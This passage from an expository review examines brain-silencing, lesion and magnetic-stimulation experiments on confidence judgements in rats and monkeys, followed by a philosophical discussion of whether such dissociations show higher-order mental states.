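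To silence the two areas, the researchers used a virus that makes neurons produce an artificial receptor. The receptor inhibits those neurons only when the rat receives a drug called CNO. Seven rats had the receptor in the anterior cingulate cortex and eight had it in the basolateral amygdala. The researchers tested each rat with CNO on some days and an inactive injection on others. Another 16 rats had a virus without the receptor, and CNO didn't produce the effects in them.

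| | Anterior cingulate cortex silenced | Basolateral amygdala silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mean wait | 3.5 seconds longer | 4.6 seconds shorter |
| Rise in waits with stronger stripes | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Meta-d′/d′ | Fell by 0.24 | No significant change |

Silencing the amygdala made the rats give up earlier at every level of difficulty, but they still waited longer when they were more likely to be right. A loss of patience should produce this pattern. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* reports a similar result in mice, which gave up waiting sooner when researchers inhibited serotonin neurons in the brainstem. Muscimol in the orbitofrontal cortex didn't change the rats' mean wait but made their waits less informative about whether they were right. Together, the two rat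 experiments suggest a double dissociation between patience and the use of confidence, but not between confidence and the decision, because neither intervention impaired the decision.

Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex is harder to interpret because it made the waits both longer and less informative. Greater patience alone would not explain why the rats waited less than normal when the patch had both high contrast and strong stripes. *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails* found that silencing this area instead made rats more impulsive when the larger reward took 8 seconds to arrive.

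A more serious problem is that the rats could probably see how noisy the patch was. On ordinary days, each step up in stripe strength lengthened their waits by 3.7 seconds after correct choices and by 1.9 seconds after errors. The odour rats instead waited less after errors when the choice was easier. Stolyarova and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the design, in which the strength and contrast of the stripes varied separately from their orientation.

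With the anterior cingulate cortex silenced, each step added only 1.2 seconds to the wait after correct choices and nothing detectable after errors. The rats therefore responded much less to the clarity of the picture, which may be an ingredient of confidence rather than confidence itself. The fall in meta-d′/d′ suggests that the waits also tracked accuracy less closely, but the weaker response to clarity could explain part of that fall. Rats choose correctly more often when the picture is clear, so waits that depend less on clarity will also predict accuracy less well across a session.

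Some p-values in this experiment are tiny, one about 10⁻⁷⁶, because the tests treat trials as separate observations. Trials from the same rat resemble each other, so these values overstate how certain the effects are in rats generally. The result for accuracy also depends on the measure. The probability of a correct choice changed by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, while d′, the signal-to-noise measure, fell by an estimated 0.26. That drop was not statistically significant, but each step up in stripe strength raised d′ by only 0.38, so a modest loss of discrimination is harder to rule out on this measure.

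Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex doesn't spare decisions in every task, either. *Optogenetic Inhibition of Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex Impairs the Ability to Initiate* (Vázquez, Maulhardt and colleagues, 2024) used light to inhibit it briefly while rats made choices whose rewards kept changing. The rats started fewer trials, chose less accurately and often failed to finish their sessions. This task involved new learning, and the method was faster and perhaps more powerful, so the result needn't conflict with the earlier finding that accuracy survived. But that finding applies only to the task and method used.

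### Computing confidence and using it

When a rat's waiting times stop following its accuracy, the rat may no longer have an estimate of how likely it is to be right, or it may have one that no longer affects how long it waits.

Computing confidence means working out the probability of being correct from the evidence and the choice. To use that probability in the time wager, the rat has to remember it for several seconds, turn it into an expectation of water, lower that expectation as time passes and compare it with what a new trial would probably bring. Losing any of these steps could produce the same flat pattern of waits. Similarly, the woman at the bus stop might stay on the bench because she has no idea whether she read the number correctly, or because she is fairly sure she did but has forgotten that the 38 is her bus.

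Lak and colleagues leave the question open but favour the relay account described earlier, in which the orbitofrontal cortex receives its confidence signal from areas involved in the perceptual decision, and the signal then joins other information about reward. This would explain why silencing the area doesn't affect the choice. It also fits the finding by Masset and colleagues that the same orbitofrontal neurons signal confidence in decisions about smells and sounds, because if each sensory system computed its own confidence, the signals could plausibly converge in a shared area further along. The finding doesn't rule out the alternative, because the orbitofrontal cortex could receive evidence from several senses and compute the confidence itself.

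*Behavioral expression of decision confidence engages disentangled confidence coding* describes recordings that also suggest rats use the confidence signal in orbitofrontal cortex. Rats performed two versions of a task that differed in how uncertain the timing of the reward was, and therefore in how useful confidence was for deciding how long to wait. A similar share of orbitofrontal neurons carried a confidence signal in both versions. But when the delays were long and variable, the neurons' combined activity lined up more closely with confidence, and the more closely it lined up, the more the rats' waiting times depended on confidence. The area therefore seems to carry the signal even when the rat makes little use of it, and to reorganize its activity when the signal becomes useful.

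Lak and colleagues also suggest a broader role for the orbitofrontal cortex. They think it matters most when an animal has to infer something's value from its current situation, and least when the animal can rely on a value stored from experience. A well-trained rat can choose left or right by habit, but it has to infer the value of waiting, because that depends on how good this particular decision was. If they are right, silencing the area would affect the wait but not the choice because only the wait relies on an inferred value. This would be true whether or not the wait involves any judgement about the rat's own decision.

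An experiment with mice supports this broader reading, since the mice had no earlier choice to bet on. Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, played mice a stream of beeps and silences in slots of 0.2 seconds. The beep became continuous at an unpredictable moment, after which a lick earned water. An earlier lick led to a 7-second timeout.

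The researchers varied how often beeps occurred before the change. When beeps filled 20% of the slots, three in a row would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a mouse that heard three could safely lick. When beeps filled 80% of the slots, three in a row would occur 51% of the time, so the mouse needed to listen longer. The mice did wait longer when beeps were more frequent. When the researchers temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice adjusted their waits less and made more licks that seemed unrelated to the sounds.

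The mice had to adjust their timing to something they could only infer, much as the rats had to adjust theirs to their confidence. Silencing had a similar effect in both, which suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex may help set waiting times from many kinds of inferred information. But the two deficits could have different causes, especially since the mice made more stray licks and the rats' average waits didn't change.

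It is also possible that silencing disrupts the comparison between staying and leaving, but the evidence from rodents conflicts. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex made choices between juices erratic. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* describes an earlier experiment in which silencing the same area in rats had no effect on similar choices, although it stopped them from adjusting their responses to a cue when the food it predicted had lost its value. The rat result favours a problem with expecting reward over one with comparing options, and confidence would influence the time wager through that expectation.

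One way to separate computing confidence from using it is to measure two behaviours that both depend on confidence. Stolyarova and colleagues did something similar when they tested how confidence affects learning. For each rat, they found two kinds of patch that it judged equally accurately but after which it waited for different lengths of time. They then reversed the rule, so that horizontal stripes meant the opposite side, and trained some rats on their high-confidence patch and others on their low-confidence one. On ordinary days, the high-confidence rats learned the new rule faster, and their accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher on average.

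Silencing either area removed this advantage. When the amygdala was silenced in the earlier waiting tests, the same rats' waits had still tracked their accuracy, so the rats were presumably still computing confidence but no longer using it to guide learning. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex disrupted both the waits and the effect on learning, as one would expect if that area acts at an earlier stage. The comparison is only suggestive, because each group had three or four rats and the learning tests came after the waiting tests.

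The orbitofrontal cortex needs a similar test. Masset and colleagues found that its confidence neurons predict both how long a rat waits and how it changes its choices on later trials. If silencing the area stopped waiting times from varying with confidence, but the changes in later choices still depended on it, the rat's brain must still be computing confidence somewhere else. If silencing disrupted both, the area might compute confidence or might relay it to several other areas.

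Silencing the area at different times would help with that ambiguity. Muscimol's effect lasts for the whole session, but light can silence neurons for a second or two. If the waits remained informative when the area was silenced only around the choice, but became less informative when it was silenced only later, the area would be more likely to hold or apply an estimate than to compute it. Knowing where the signal goes next would also help. In *Anatomical and functional dissection of orbitofrontal cortex neurons' contributions to decision confidence*, Anderson, Lambourne and colleagues (2024) describe its destinations as still unclear. They have begun to record from orbitofrontal neurons in rats while identifying which deeper brain regions each neuron projects to.

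## Inactivation, lesions and magnetic stimulation in monkeys

Researchers have disrupted a wider range of brain areas in monkeys than in rats, from the thalamus to the front tip of the frontal lobe. Some of the monkeys were betting on whether their memories were correct. In the main experiments, decisions stayed about as accurate as before, but the evidence that the monkeys became worse at judging those decisions varies in strength.

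### More opt-outs after silencing the pulvinar

The pulvinar, a nucleus at the back of the thalamus, exchanges signals with much of the visual cortex. In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (2013), Komura and colleagues recorded from it while monkeys categorised visual displays. According to a later account in *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of its neurons fired more when the monkeys behaved as if they were sure of their answer, whatever it was. When the monkeys could opt out of a decision for a smaller reward, lower firing predicted that they would, even when the displays were equally noisy.

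When the researchers silenced the pulvinar with muscimol, the monkeys escaped more often but categorised the displays just as accurately. They seemed to have lost confidence in their decisions, but they would also have escaped more often if the drug had made them less willing to take risks.

Suppose a monkey faces three equally common kinds of decision, which it gets right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and escaping earns it 70% of the full reward. Normally it should escape only from the first kind. The table compares this monkey with one that has become cautious and won't gamble on less than an 80% chance of being right, one that underestimates its chances by 10 percentage points, and one that escapes at random.

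| | Decisions it attempts | Escapes | Accuracy on attempted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The 75% and 90% kinds | 33% | 82.5% |
| Cautious | The 90% kind | 67% | 90% |
| Underconfident | The 90% kind | 67% | 90% |
| Escapes at random | A random third | 67% | 75% |

The cautious monkey and the underconfident one make exactly the same choices, so counting escapes can't distinguish them. Both keep their metacognitive sensitivity, because they still escape from their worst decisions first. Only the last monkey has stopped tracking its accuracy. A rise in escapes is therefore weaker evidence of lost metacognitive sensitivity than the change in the rats' waits, which became shorter after correct choices and longer after errors.

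Subias and colleagues summarise Carruthers and Williams's argument that an animal in a task like this may simply assess how risky an option is, without being aware of its own uncertainty. On this view, silencing the pulvinar might make a difficult display seem like a worse gamble without affecting any judgement the monkey makes about its own decision.

A loss of attention is another possible explanation. *Cerebral hierarchies* interprets the pulvinar signal as expected precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable its sensory signals are, and this estimate could also help determine how strongly the brain responds to those signals. A serious loss of attention should have made the monkeys worse at categorising, so their unchanged performance is evidence against one, but a mild loss is harder to rule out.

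A later paper, *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, silenced the upper part of the pulvinar on one side of the brain while two monkeys discriminated between colours and answered with eye movements. The monkeys' d′ hardly changed, which supports the finding that they can decide well without this area. But they became less inclined to choose stimuli on the side of space opposite the injection, especially when there was also a stimulus on the other side. In an escape task, such a bias could make a monkey choose the escape option more often just because of where it appears.

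### Bets on remembered pictures

A change that affects only some bets is harder to attribute to caution. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) found such changes in metamemory, the ability to judge one's own memory.

Two female Japanese macaques saw four pictures one after another, each for 0.7 seconds. A few seconds later, they saw a test picture beside a "not seen" symbol. They moved a joystick towards the picture if it had been one of the four and towards the symbol if it hadn't. They received no feedback, and at least four seconds later they bet on their answer.

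| | Monkey E | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| High bet, correct answer | 0.8 ml | 1.1 ml |
| High bet, wrong answer | Nothing, plus a 10-second timeout | Nothing, plus a 10-second timeout |
| Low bet, correct answer | 0.6 ml | 0.6 ml |
| Low bet, wrong answer | 0.5 ml | 0.4 ml |

If reward size were all that mattered, monkey E should have bet high whenever her confidence was above 0.71, and monkey O whenever hers was above 0.44. Even a guess has a 0.5 chance of being right, so monkey O should always have bet high. But the researchers had adjusted the payoffs until each monkey used the two bets about equally often, so the timeout or a dislike of getting nothing must have made monkey O bet high less often. The bets depended on more than confidence, although both monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

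The researchers scored the bets with the phi coefficient, φ, which is the correlation between answering correctly and betting high:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct answers with high and low bets, and *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for wrong answers. A value of 0 means the bets are unrelated to accuracy, and 1 means the monkey bets high after every correct answer and low after every error. Unlike the type-2 AUROC, φ can change if a monkey merely becomes more or less inclined to bet high, so the researchers also used a measure based on meta-d′.

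To find out which areas to silence, they scanned the monkeys' brains during the task. They compared activity on trials that ended in high and low bets, while the monkey was recognising the picture. For the first three pictures in the list, they found an important difference in area 9, in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex. For the last picture, which the monkeys recognised faster, the difference was further back, at the front of the supplementary eye field. This is the area where Middlebrooks and Sommer had found activity linking a decision to the appropriate bet. In both areas, the difference was larger in sessions when the monkeys bet better on the corresponding pictures.

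The researchers then injected muscimol into one area at a time, on both sides of the brain, in nine sessions per area. They compared each monkey's performance before the injection with its performance 30 to 90 minutes afterwards.

| | φ for the first three pictures | φ for the last picture | φ for pictures not in the list | Recognition (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 9 silenced | Lower (*p* = 0.001) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
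| Supplementary eye field silenced | No significant change | Lower (*p* = 0.046) | No significant change | No significant change |

Saline injections had no such effect. This is a double dissociation between bets on older memories and bets on a very recent one. A general change in caution, motivation or expected reward can't easily explain it, because the monkey didn't know in advance which picture would come up and the payoffs were the same for every picture. It also can't be explained by one kind of bet being more easily disrupted than the other.

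The evidence that recognition survived is less precise. The monkeys typically completed 60 trials before the injection and 60 after it. Half of the test pictures came from the list, so if the four positions were equally common, only seven or eight trials per test concerned the last picture. With so few trials, φ is very sensitive to individual bets:

| | Correct, high bet (*a*) | Correct, low bet (*b*) | Wrong, high bet (*c*) | Wrong, low bet (*d*) | φ |
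|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trials | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Two bets changed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |

Even on days without an injection, monkey E's φ for the last picture fell by 0.20 on average between the first and second tests. The researchers corrected for such changes, which here made the effect of muscimol look smaller. Averaging over nine sessions also helps, but they provide only about 68 trials with the last picture after the injection and 200 with the first three. If the monkeys recognised about 70% of these pictures, the margin of error on a change in accuracy would be roughly 15 percentage points for the last picture and 9 for the others. Recognition could have worsened noticeably without the researchers detecting it.

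Area 9 might therefore contribute a little to older memories themselves, and the supplementary eye field to recent ones. Silencing either area would then slightly weaken the memories it supports and disrupt bets on those memories more. The double dissociation doesn't exclude this, because it separates the two kinds of bet from each other, not from the memories. Miyamoto and colleagues also cite earlier work by Petrides, in which lesions of a wider region including area 9 impaired monkeys on memory tasks. Those tasks may have depended on a kind of monitoring, because the monkeys had to keep track of what they had chosen or of the order of events, but the region may still have some role in memory.

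Miyamoto and colleagues think the two frontal areas read out confidence from memory networks elsewhere. On trials where the monkeys went on to bet high, activity in area 9 was more closely coupled with one part of the parietal cortex, and activity in the supplementary eye field with another. The same parietal areas are active when monkeys recognise pictures without having to bet. This fits the idea that judging the memory is a separate stage, although the coupling doesn't show which way the signals travel.

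### Bets on pictures that were not in the list

Silencing those two areas had little effect on bets about pictures that were not in the list. A monkey that correctly answers "not seen" has no memory of seeing the picture in the list, so it has to judge whether lacking that memory is good evidence that the picture wasn't there. A person makes a similar judgment when deciding how sure they are that they have never met somebody.

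In *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience* (2018), Miyamoto and colleagues traced these bets to area 10, the frontopolar cortex at the front of the brain. The monkeys again decided whether a picture was from a set they had just seen, then bet on their answer. According to Juntendo University (2018), only activity in the upper part of area 10 predicted how well the monkeys bet on unseen pictures, while activity in area 9 predicted how well they bet on seen ones. Silencing area 10 impaired the bets on unseen pictures but not the ability to identify those pictures as new.

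The researchers call this awareness of ignorance, which can suggest more than the task requires. The 2017 experiment reused the same 1,000 pictures day after day, so an "unseen" picture was only one missing from the current list, and the monkey might have seen it many times before. The monkey could judge such a picture by how recently it seemed to have appeared. A weak sense of familiarity might then make the monkey confident in a "not seen" answer, as a strong one might for a "seen" answer.

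But if one circuit compared familiarity with a boundary, silencing it should disrupt both kinds of bet. The selective effects suggest that the monkey's brain assesses the two answers at least partly in different places. It must still turn either assessment into the same choice between a high and a low bet. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2022) reports a possible route found in later work by Miyamoto and colleagues. In this account, a posterior part of the inferior parietal cortex belongs to the betting circuit and signals the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which implements the bet.

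Silencing the last part of such a route should disrupt every kind of bet, whereas silencing an area that handles one kind of memory should disrupt only some bets. The frontal injections in monkeys had the more selective effect, so they are better evidence than the pulvinar experiment that the drug interfered with assessing the answer and not only with betting.

### Lesions and the speed of a choice

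Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied permanent lesions, which can show whether monkeys learn to manage without an area, as temporary silencing can't. Surgeons had removed the superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes the outer part of area 9 and the upper part of area 46, in three monkeys. Another three had lost much of the orbitofrontal cortex, and seven monkeys without lesions served as controls.

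The monkeys had to remember the position of a red cross on a touchscreen. They touched the cross, then a blue square in the centre. After a delay, two red crosses appeared, and touching the one in the original position earned a food pellet. In one version, the researchers varied the delay from 1 to 16 seconds. In the other, they varied the distance between the two crosses from 5 to 23 centimetres, since crosses close together are harder to distinguish.

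Neither lesion impaired the monkeys' memory for position. In the version with varying distances, however, the monkeys with dorsolateral lesions had lower metamemory scores than the six controls that completed it, while the monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions did not. The pattern was the same for φ and for two versions of meta-d′/d′.

The agreement between the three measures is less reassuring because they all use response speed as a proxy for confidence. Kwok and colleagues counted a choice as confident if it was faster than that monkey's median and as unconfident if it was slower; the monkeys never placed bets. The score therefore reflects how much more often fast choices were correct than slow ones. A monkey could show this pattern without monitoring its memory, since a clear memory may simply lead to a quick and accurate touch. A lesion that weakened the link between speed and accuracy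 would lower the score even if it had no effect on confidence.

Whether a monkey's response time predicts its confidence probably depends on the task. In the 2017 memory task, Miyamoto and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between answers followed by high bets and those followed by low bets. Cai and colleagues, whose study is discussed next, found no correlation between reaction time and waiting time in monkeys without stimulation. In Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's moving-dot task, however, monkeys bet lower after slower decisions.

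Kwok and colleagues also report a double dissociation. They used existing data from a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a monkey matches shapes by colour or form and must notice when the rewarded rule changes without warning.

| | Memory for position | Metamemory score | Updating the value of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior dorsolateral lesion | Spared | Impaired | Spared |
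| Orbitofrontal lesion | Spared | Spared | Impaired |

The lesions dissociate the metamemory score from updating the value of a rule. This shows that the orbitofrontal lesions were large enough to affect behaviour and that the dorsolateral lesions didn't make the monkeys worse at everything. It doesn't separate confidence from the decision in both directions, because neither lesion impaired memory for position while sparing the metamemory score.

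The groups are also small, and the researchers had not recorded which side of the screen the correct cross was on. The standard calculation of meta-d′ needs two types of stimulus, such as left and right, so they divided the trials between the types at random. This is reasonable if the monkeys had no preference for one side, but the data can't show whether they had one.

### A magnetic pulse during the judgement

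Muscimol and lesions affect an area throughout the task. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022), Cai, Jin and colleagues used single pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation to find out when an area matters. They targeted area 46d, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in two monkeys, Neptune and Uranus. The monkeys judged the resolution of pictures and then bet their time by keeping a hand on the screen.

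On some trials the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, while the monkey was judging them. On others it came 100 milliseconds after the choice, once the wait had begun. The researchers compared these pulses with sham stimulation given at the same times.

| | Pulse during the judgement | Pulse at the start of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change | No significant change |
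| Reaction time | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mean wait | No significant change | No significant change |
| Meta-d′/d′, Neptune | Lower (*p* = 0.002) | No significant change |
| Meta-d′/d′, Uranus | Lower (*p* = 0.013) | No significant change |

In errors and catch trials with sham stimulation during the judgement, the odds that the monkey had chosen correctly rose with each extra second of waiting, by 16% in Neptune and 19% in Uranus, so they at least doubled over five seconds. With real pulses at that time, the odds barely changed with each extra second in either monkey.

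The average wait stayed steady, which is evidence against a change in patience, as it was in the rats. The pulse also flattened the folded X pattern that the waits otherwise formed. As in the other monkey experiments, a small loss of accuracy remains possible. Each monkey completed about 1,170 trials with a real or sham pulse during the judgement. If it was right on about 75% of them, the margin of error on the difference between real and sham trials would be around 5 percentage points. But a 5-point drop would be too small to explain why the waits became almost unrelated to accuracy.

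The timing suggests that area 46d contributes to confidence while the monkey is making the decision. If the area only converted a finished confidence estimate into a waiting time, a pulse during the judgement should have done less harm than one just after it. Cai and colleagues' result also fits the recordings by Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch, in which neural activity began to predict the direction choice and the bet at the same time. By the start of the wait, other areas may already have received whatever area 46d contributes.

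The lack of an effect at the start of the wait is less informative. A single pulse disturbs the cortex only briefly, and the monkeys waited for several seconds. Area 46d might hold or use the confidence estimate later in the wait, or recover from the pulse in time to do so. The researchers would need to deliver pulses throughout the wait to rule out these possibilities.

When the monkeys received real pulses during the judgement, they also waited less after slower choices. The correlation between reaction time and waiting time was −0.195, whereas there was no significant correlation under sham stimulation. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had lost their usual sense of confidence and began to use their own speed instead. Slower choices were more often wrong, but the correlation between reaction time and accuracy was only −0.086 on the same trials, so waits based partly on speed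 would still be almost unrelated to whether the monkey was right.

This explanation is tentative. Reaction time accounted for only about 4% of the variation in waits, and the difference from the sham condition was modest (*p* = 0.025). Using one's speed as a clue also isn't necessarily a sign of lost metacognition, because people in the experiments by Kiani and colleagues seemed to ordinarily base their confidence partly on decision time.

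Evidence from people that this region plays a role is mixed. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* cites an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of frontopolar area 10 changed people's confidence judgements, but stimulation of area 46 did not. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* calls the evidence for a causal role of the lateral prefrontal cortex controversial. In its experiment, an intervention in the area affected people's awareness of how well they had judged which way a face was turned, but not their awareness of how well they had judged its expression.

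### Predicting success before a decision

A monkey can also estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) offered four macaques a choice between two displays of moving dots. The researchers then rotated the chosen display by 90 degrees, so that the monkey couldn't prepare its answer in advance, and the monkey had to judge the direction of the dots.

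The white display always earned a reward if the monkey judged it correctly, but between 3% and 75% of its dots moved together, so it could be very hard or quite easy. The blue display was always easy, but a correct answer earned a reward only some of the time. The number of blue dots showed the chance of a reward, with 10 dots meaning 10% and 90 dots meaning 90%. A monkey that gets a certain white display right 80% of the time should prefer that display to 60 blue dots but not to 90.

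All four monkeys chose the white display more often when it was the better option. Across all displays, three of the monkeys also chose it more often as its motion became clearer, and all four did when the researchers left out the hardest displays. The monkeys may have learned how often each kind of white display led to a reward, as in the earlier opt-out tasks. The researchers' best evidence against this is that the monkeys judged the white display more accurately when they had chosen it over a good blue option than over a poor one. That comparison is most useful when the white displays are equally clear, because a monkey would normally turn down a good blue option only for a white one that looked easy.

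In brain scans, activity in area 45a, on the side of the frontal lobe, varied with the monkey's chance of judging the white display correctly. Activity in area 47/12o, at the border of the orbitofrontal cortex, varied with the odds that the blue dots represented. The researchers then disrupted each area with ultrasound. They interpret the combined results as evidence that area 45a helps monkeys predict their own performance and area 47/12o helps them evaluate what the environment will provide.

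### The orbitofrontal cortex in rats and monkeys

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made rats' waiting times less informative about their accuracy, but removing much of it had no detectable effect on monkeys' metamemory scores. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the results.

| | Rats | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which odour is stronger | Where a cross had been |
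| Measure of confidence | Time spent waiting for water | Speed of the choice |
| Intervention | Muscimol, for part of a day | Permanent lesion |
| Part of the orbitofrontal cortex | Lower outer part | Areas 11, 13 and 14 |
| Animals in the key group | 4 | 3 |
| Measure of confidence after the intervention | Less informative | Not impaired |

The difference in measure alone may explain the conflict. If the orbitofrontal cortex combines a confidence signal from elsewhere with information about reward, as Lak and colleagues suspect, an animal without the area could still choose faster when its memory is clearer, because its speed doesn't depend on estimating the value of waiting. The monkeys' difficulty with changing rules fits this account, since they had to update the value of a rule after a change in reward.

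The 2026 experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. It links reward odds that don't depend on the monkey's skill to an area at the orbitofrontal border, and the monkey's own chance of success to an area outside it. But the monkeys were making predictions, whereas the rats were waiting for the result of a choice they had already made.

Confidence in memory and confidence in perception may also depend on different brain areas. Cai and colleagues compared the two in four monkeys and concluded that metacognition in macaques is highly specific to one or the other. Orbitofrontal neurons in rats signal confidence in decisions about both smells and sounds, but both kinds of decision are perceptual. The orbitofrontal cortex could therefore matter for confidence in perception but not in memory, in either species.

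The experiments also may not have disrupted corresponding tissue. The rat's orbitofrontal cortex lacks the layer of small, densely packed cells found in most of the monkey's, so its closest counterpart in a monkey may lie towards the back of the orbital surface. The lesions spared the neighbouring insula, where the cortex also lacks that layer, and area 12 on the outer side. Even if the lesions covered the right area, the monkeys' brains had time to reorganise, while the rats were tested within about half an hour of the injection. With only three monkeys, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

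These differences make the conflict weak evidence that confidence depends on different areas in rats and monkeys. A closer comparison would temporarily silence the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys while they bet their time, as Cai and colleagues' monkeys did. If their waits stayed informative, a species difference would become more likely. Researchers could also check whether rats' faster choices remain more accurate than their slower ones after muscimol. If they do, even while the rats' waits become uninformative, the choice of measure would explain much of the apparent disagreement.

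## Whether separability shows a higher-order state

In several experiments on rats and monkeys, an intervention made the animals' bets less informative without detectably changing the accuracy of their decisions. It is tempting to conclude that the intervention removed a higher-order state, one that was about the decision. That conclusion takes five steps:

1. An intervention can impair an animal's confidence reports and leave its first-order decisions intact.
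2. The reports therefore depend on a mechanism that the decisions don't need.
3. This mechanism produces a state that varies with how likely the decision is to be correct.
4. A state that varies in this way with a decision is about the decision, or about the evidence behind it.
5. The decision and its evidence are mental states, so the animal has a distinct state about one of its own mental states.

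The muscimol experiment in rats and the magnetic pulses in monkeys support step 1 well, if "intact" allows for a loss of a few percentage points. Step 5 follows almost directly from the definition of a higher-order state. Steps 2 to 4 are harder to defend, especially step 4.

### From a dissociation to a separate mechanism

Step 2 can fail if choosing and betting draw on one shared resource, such as attention. Suppose a rat normally has 100 units of attention. Its choices reach full accuracy with 60 units, but its bets need 90 to be fully informative. A drug that removes 30 units makes the bets less informative and leaves the choices as accurate as before, although the rat has no mechanism that serves only the bets. An experimenter can check for this by raising the dose or by making the decisions harder, so that they need more of the resource. If the resource is shared, accuracy should then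 begin to fall too.

A double dissociation would rule out this simple account, but it wouldn't show that the brain has two separate modules. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. It notes that the usual inference from such cases has assumed modularity, an assumption critics have attacked at length.

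Some of the evidence that dissociations don't require separate systems came from artificial networks. Plaut (1995) described a network that linked written words to their meanings. Damage in one place hurt performance on abstract words more, and damage in another hurt performance on concrete words more, but no part of the network handled only one kind of word. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* makes a similar case about human memory. It simulates both single and double dissociations by changing only a few parameters in a model that stores memories as sets of features and has no separate verbal and visual stores.

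Individual variation can also produce the pattern. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the same bundle of fibres between language areas. Patients who were worse at naming pictures were generally worse at repeating words, with a correlation of 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. Someone who saw only these two might infer that naming and repetition have separate pathways. Researchers who compare three or four animals with three or four others run a similar risk.

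Dunn and Kirsner (2003) objected to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Separate modules would produce one, but so might other arrangements. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* criticizes a related habit in research on concepts, that of treating evidence against one theory as proof of its rival without showing that the things the rival posits exist. Similarly, evidence against a single circuit for choice and confidence isn't yet evidence for a higher-order state.

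Dissociations are still useful evidence. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes a patient, JB, whose selective loss of short-term memory for speech sounds matched selective damage in her brain, and concludes that subtracting a component and seeing what is lost does work, at least for some systems. The silencing experiments in rats fit this more modest use. The waits changed in a specific way that grogginess or impatience would not produce, so it is reasonable to infer that they depend on something the choices can do without. That could be a whole circuit for judging decisions or just a single connection.

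### A second wire

Even a very simple device can produce the dissociation. On each trial, a sensor gives it a number, *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 if the dots are moving right or −1 if they are moving left. One wire carries the sign of *x* to the part that chooses, which picks right when *x* is positive and left when it is negative. A second wire carries the absolute value of *x* to the part that bets.

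The device is correct whenever the noise fails to push *x* across zero, which happens on 84% of trials. Errors usually come from values of *x* just past zero, so the second wire tends to carry a smaller number after an error. If we cut it and the device bets the same average amount every time, we get these results:

| | Accuracy | Average bet after correct choices | Average bet after errors | Type-2 AUROC |
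|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wires intact | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Second wire cut | 84% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.50 |

Muscimol produced much the same pattern in the rats. Step 1 is true of the device, and so are steps 2 and 3, because the bets depend on a wire that the choices don't need and that carries a number related to accuracy.

But no part of the device has to represent a mental state. The number *x* measures the motion of the dots, and its size measures how clearly they seem to move one way. The second wire, like the first, carries noisy information about the dots. Li and Wang's simulated "confidence neurons" are a neural version of this device, and cutting their output would spoil the bets too.

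The device meets the first three conditions without having a higher-order state, so the dissociation doesn't show that a rat has one. Rats are more complicated than the device, and their confidence may work differently. But attributing a higher-order state to the rat requires a reason that wouldn't apply equally to the second wire.

### Two readings of the same signal

Step 4 would supply that reason if a signal were about whatever it covaries with. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses language models, but its argument against this idea is general. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes. Following the philosopher William Ramsey, the paper says that calling the strip a representation explains little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, a signal that reliably follows another signal in the same brain may just be a link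 in a causal chain.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that first-order states might be enough to explain how animals behave when they are uncertain. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, and a weak belief leads to different behaviour from a strong one. Suppose a monkey judges it 60% likely that the dots are moving right, and the sure target gives 70% of the full reward. The monkey should choose the sure target, because looking right would give only 60% on average. The monkey's judgement is about the dots. In the same way, a rat can keep waiting because it judges that this port probably has water.

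The odour task can't separate this judgement from one about the rat's own choice, because the rat gets water only if its choice was correct. Carruthers's proposal can explain the bets without higher-order states, but it doesn't rule out that animals have them. Many researchers will prefer this simpler explanation until there is evidence against it.

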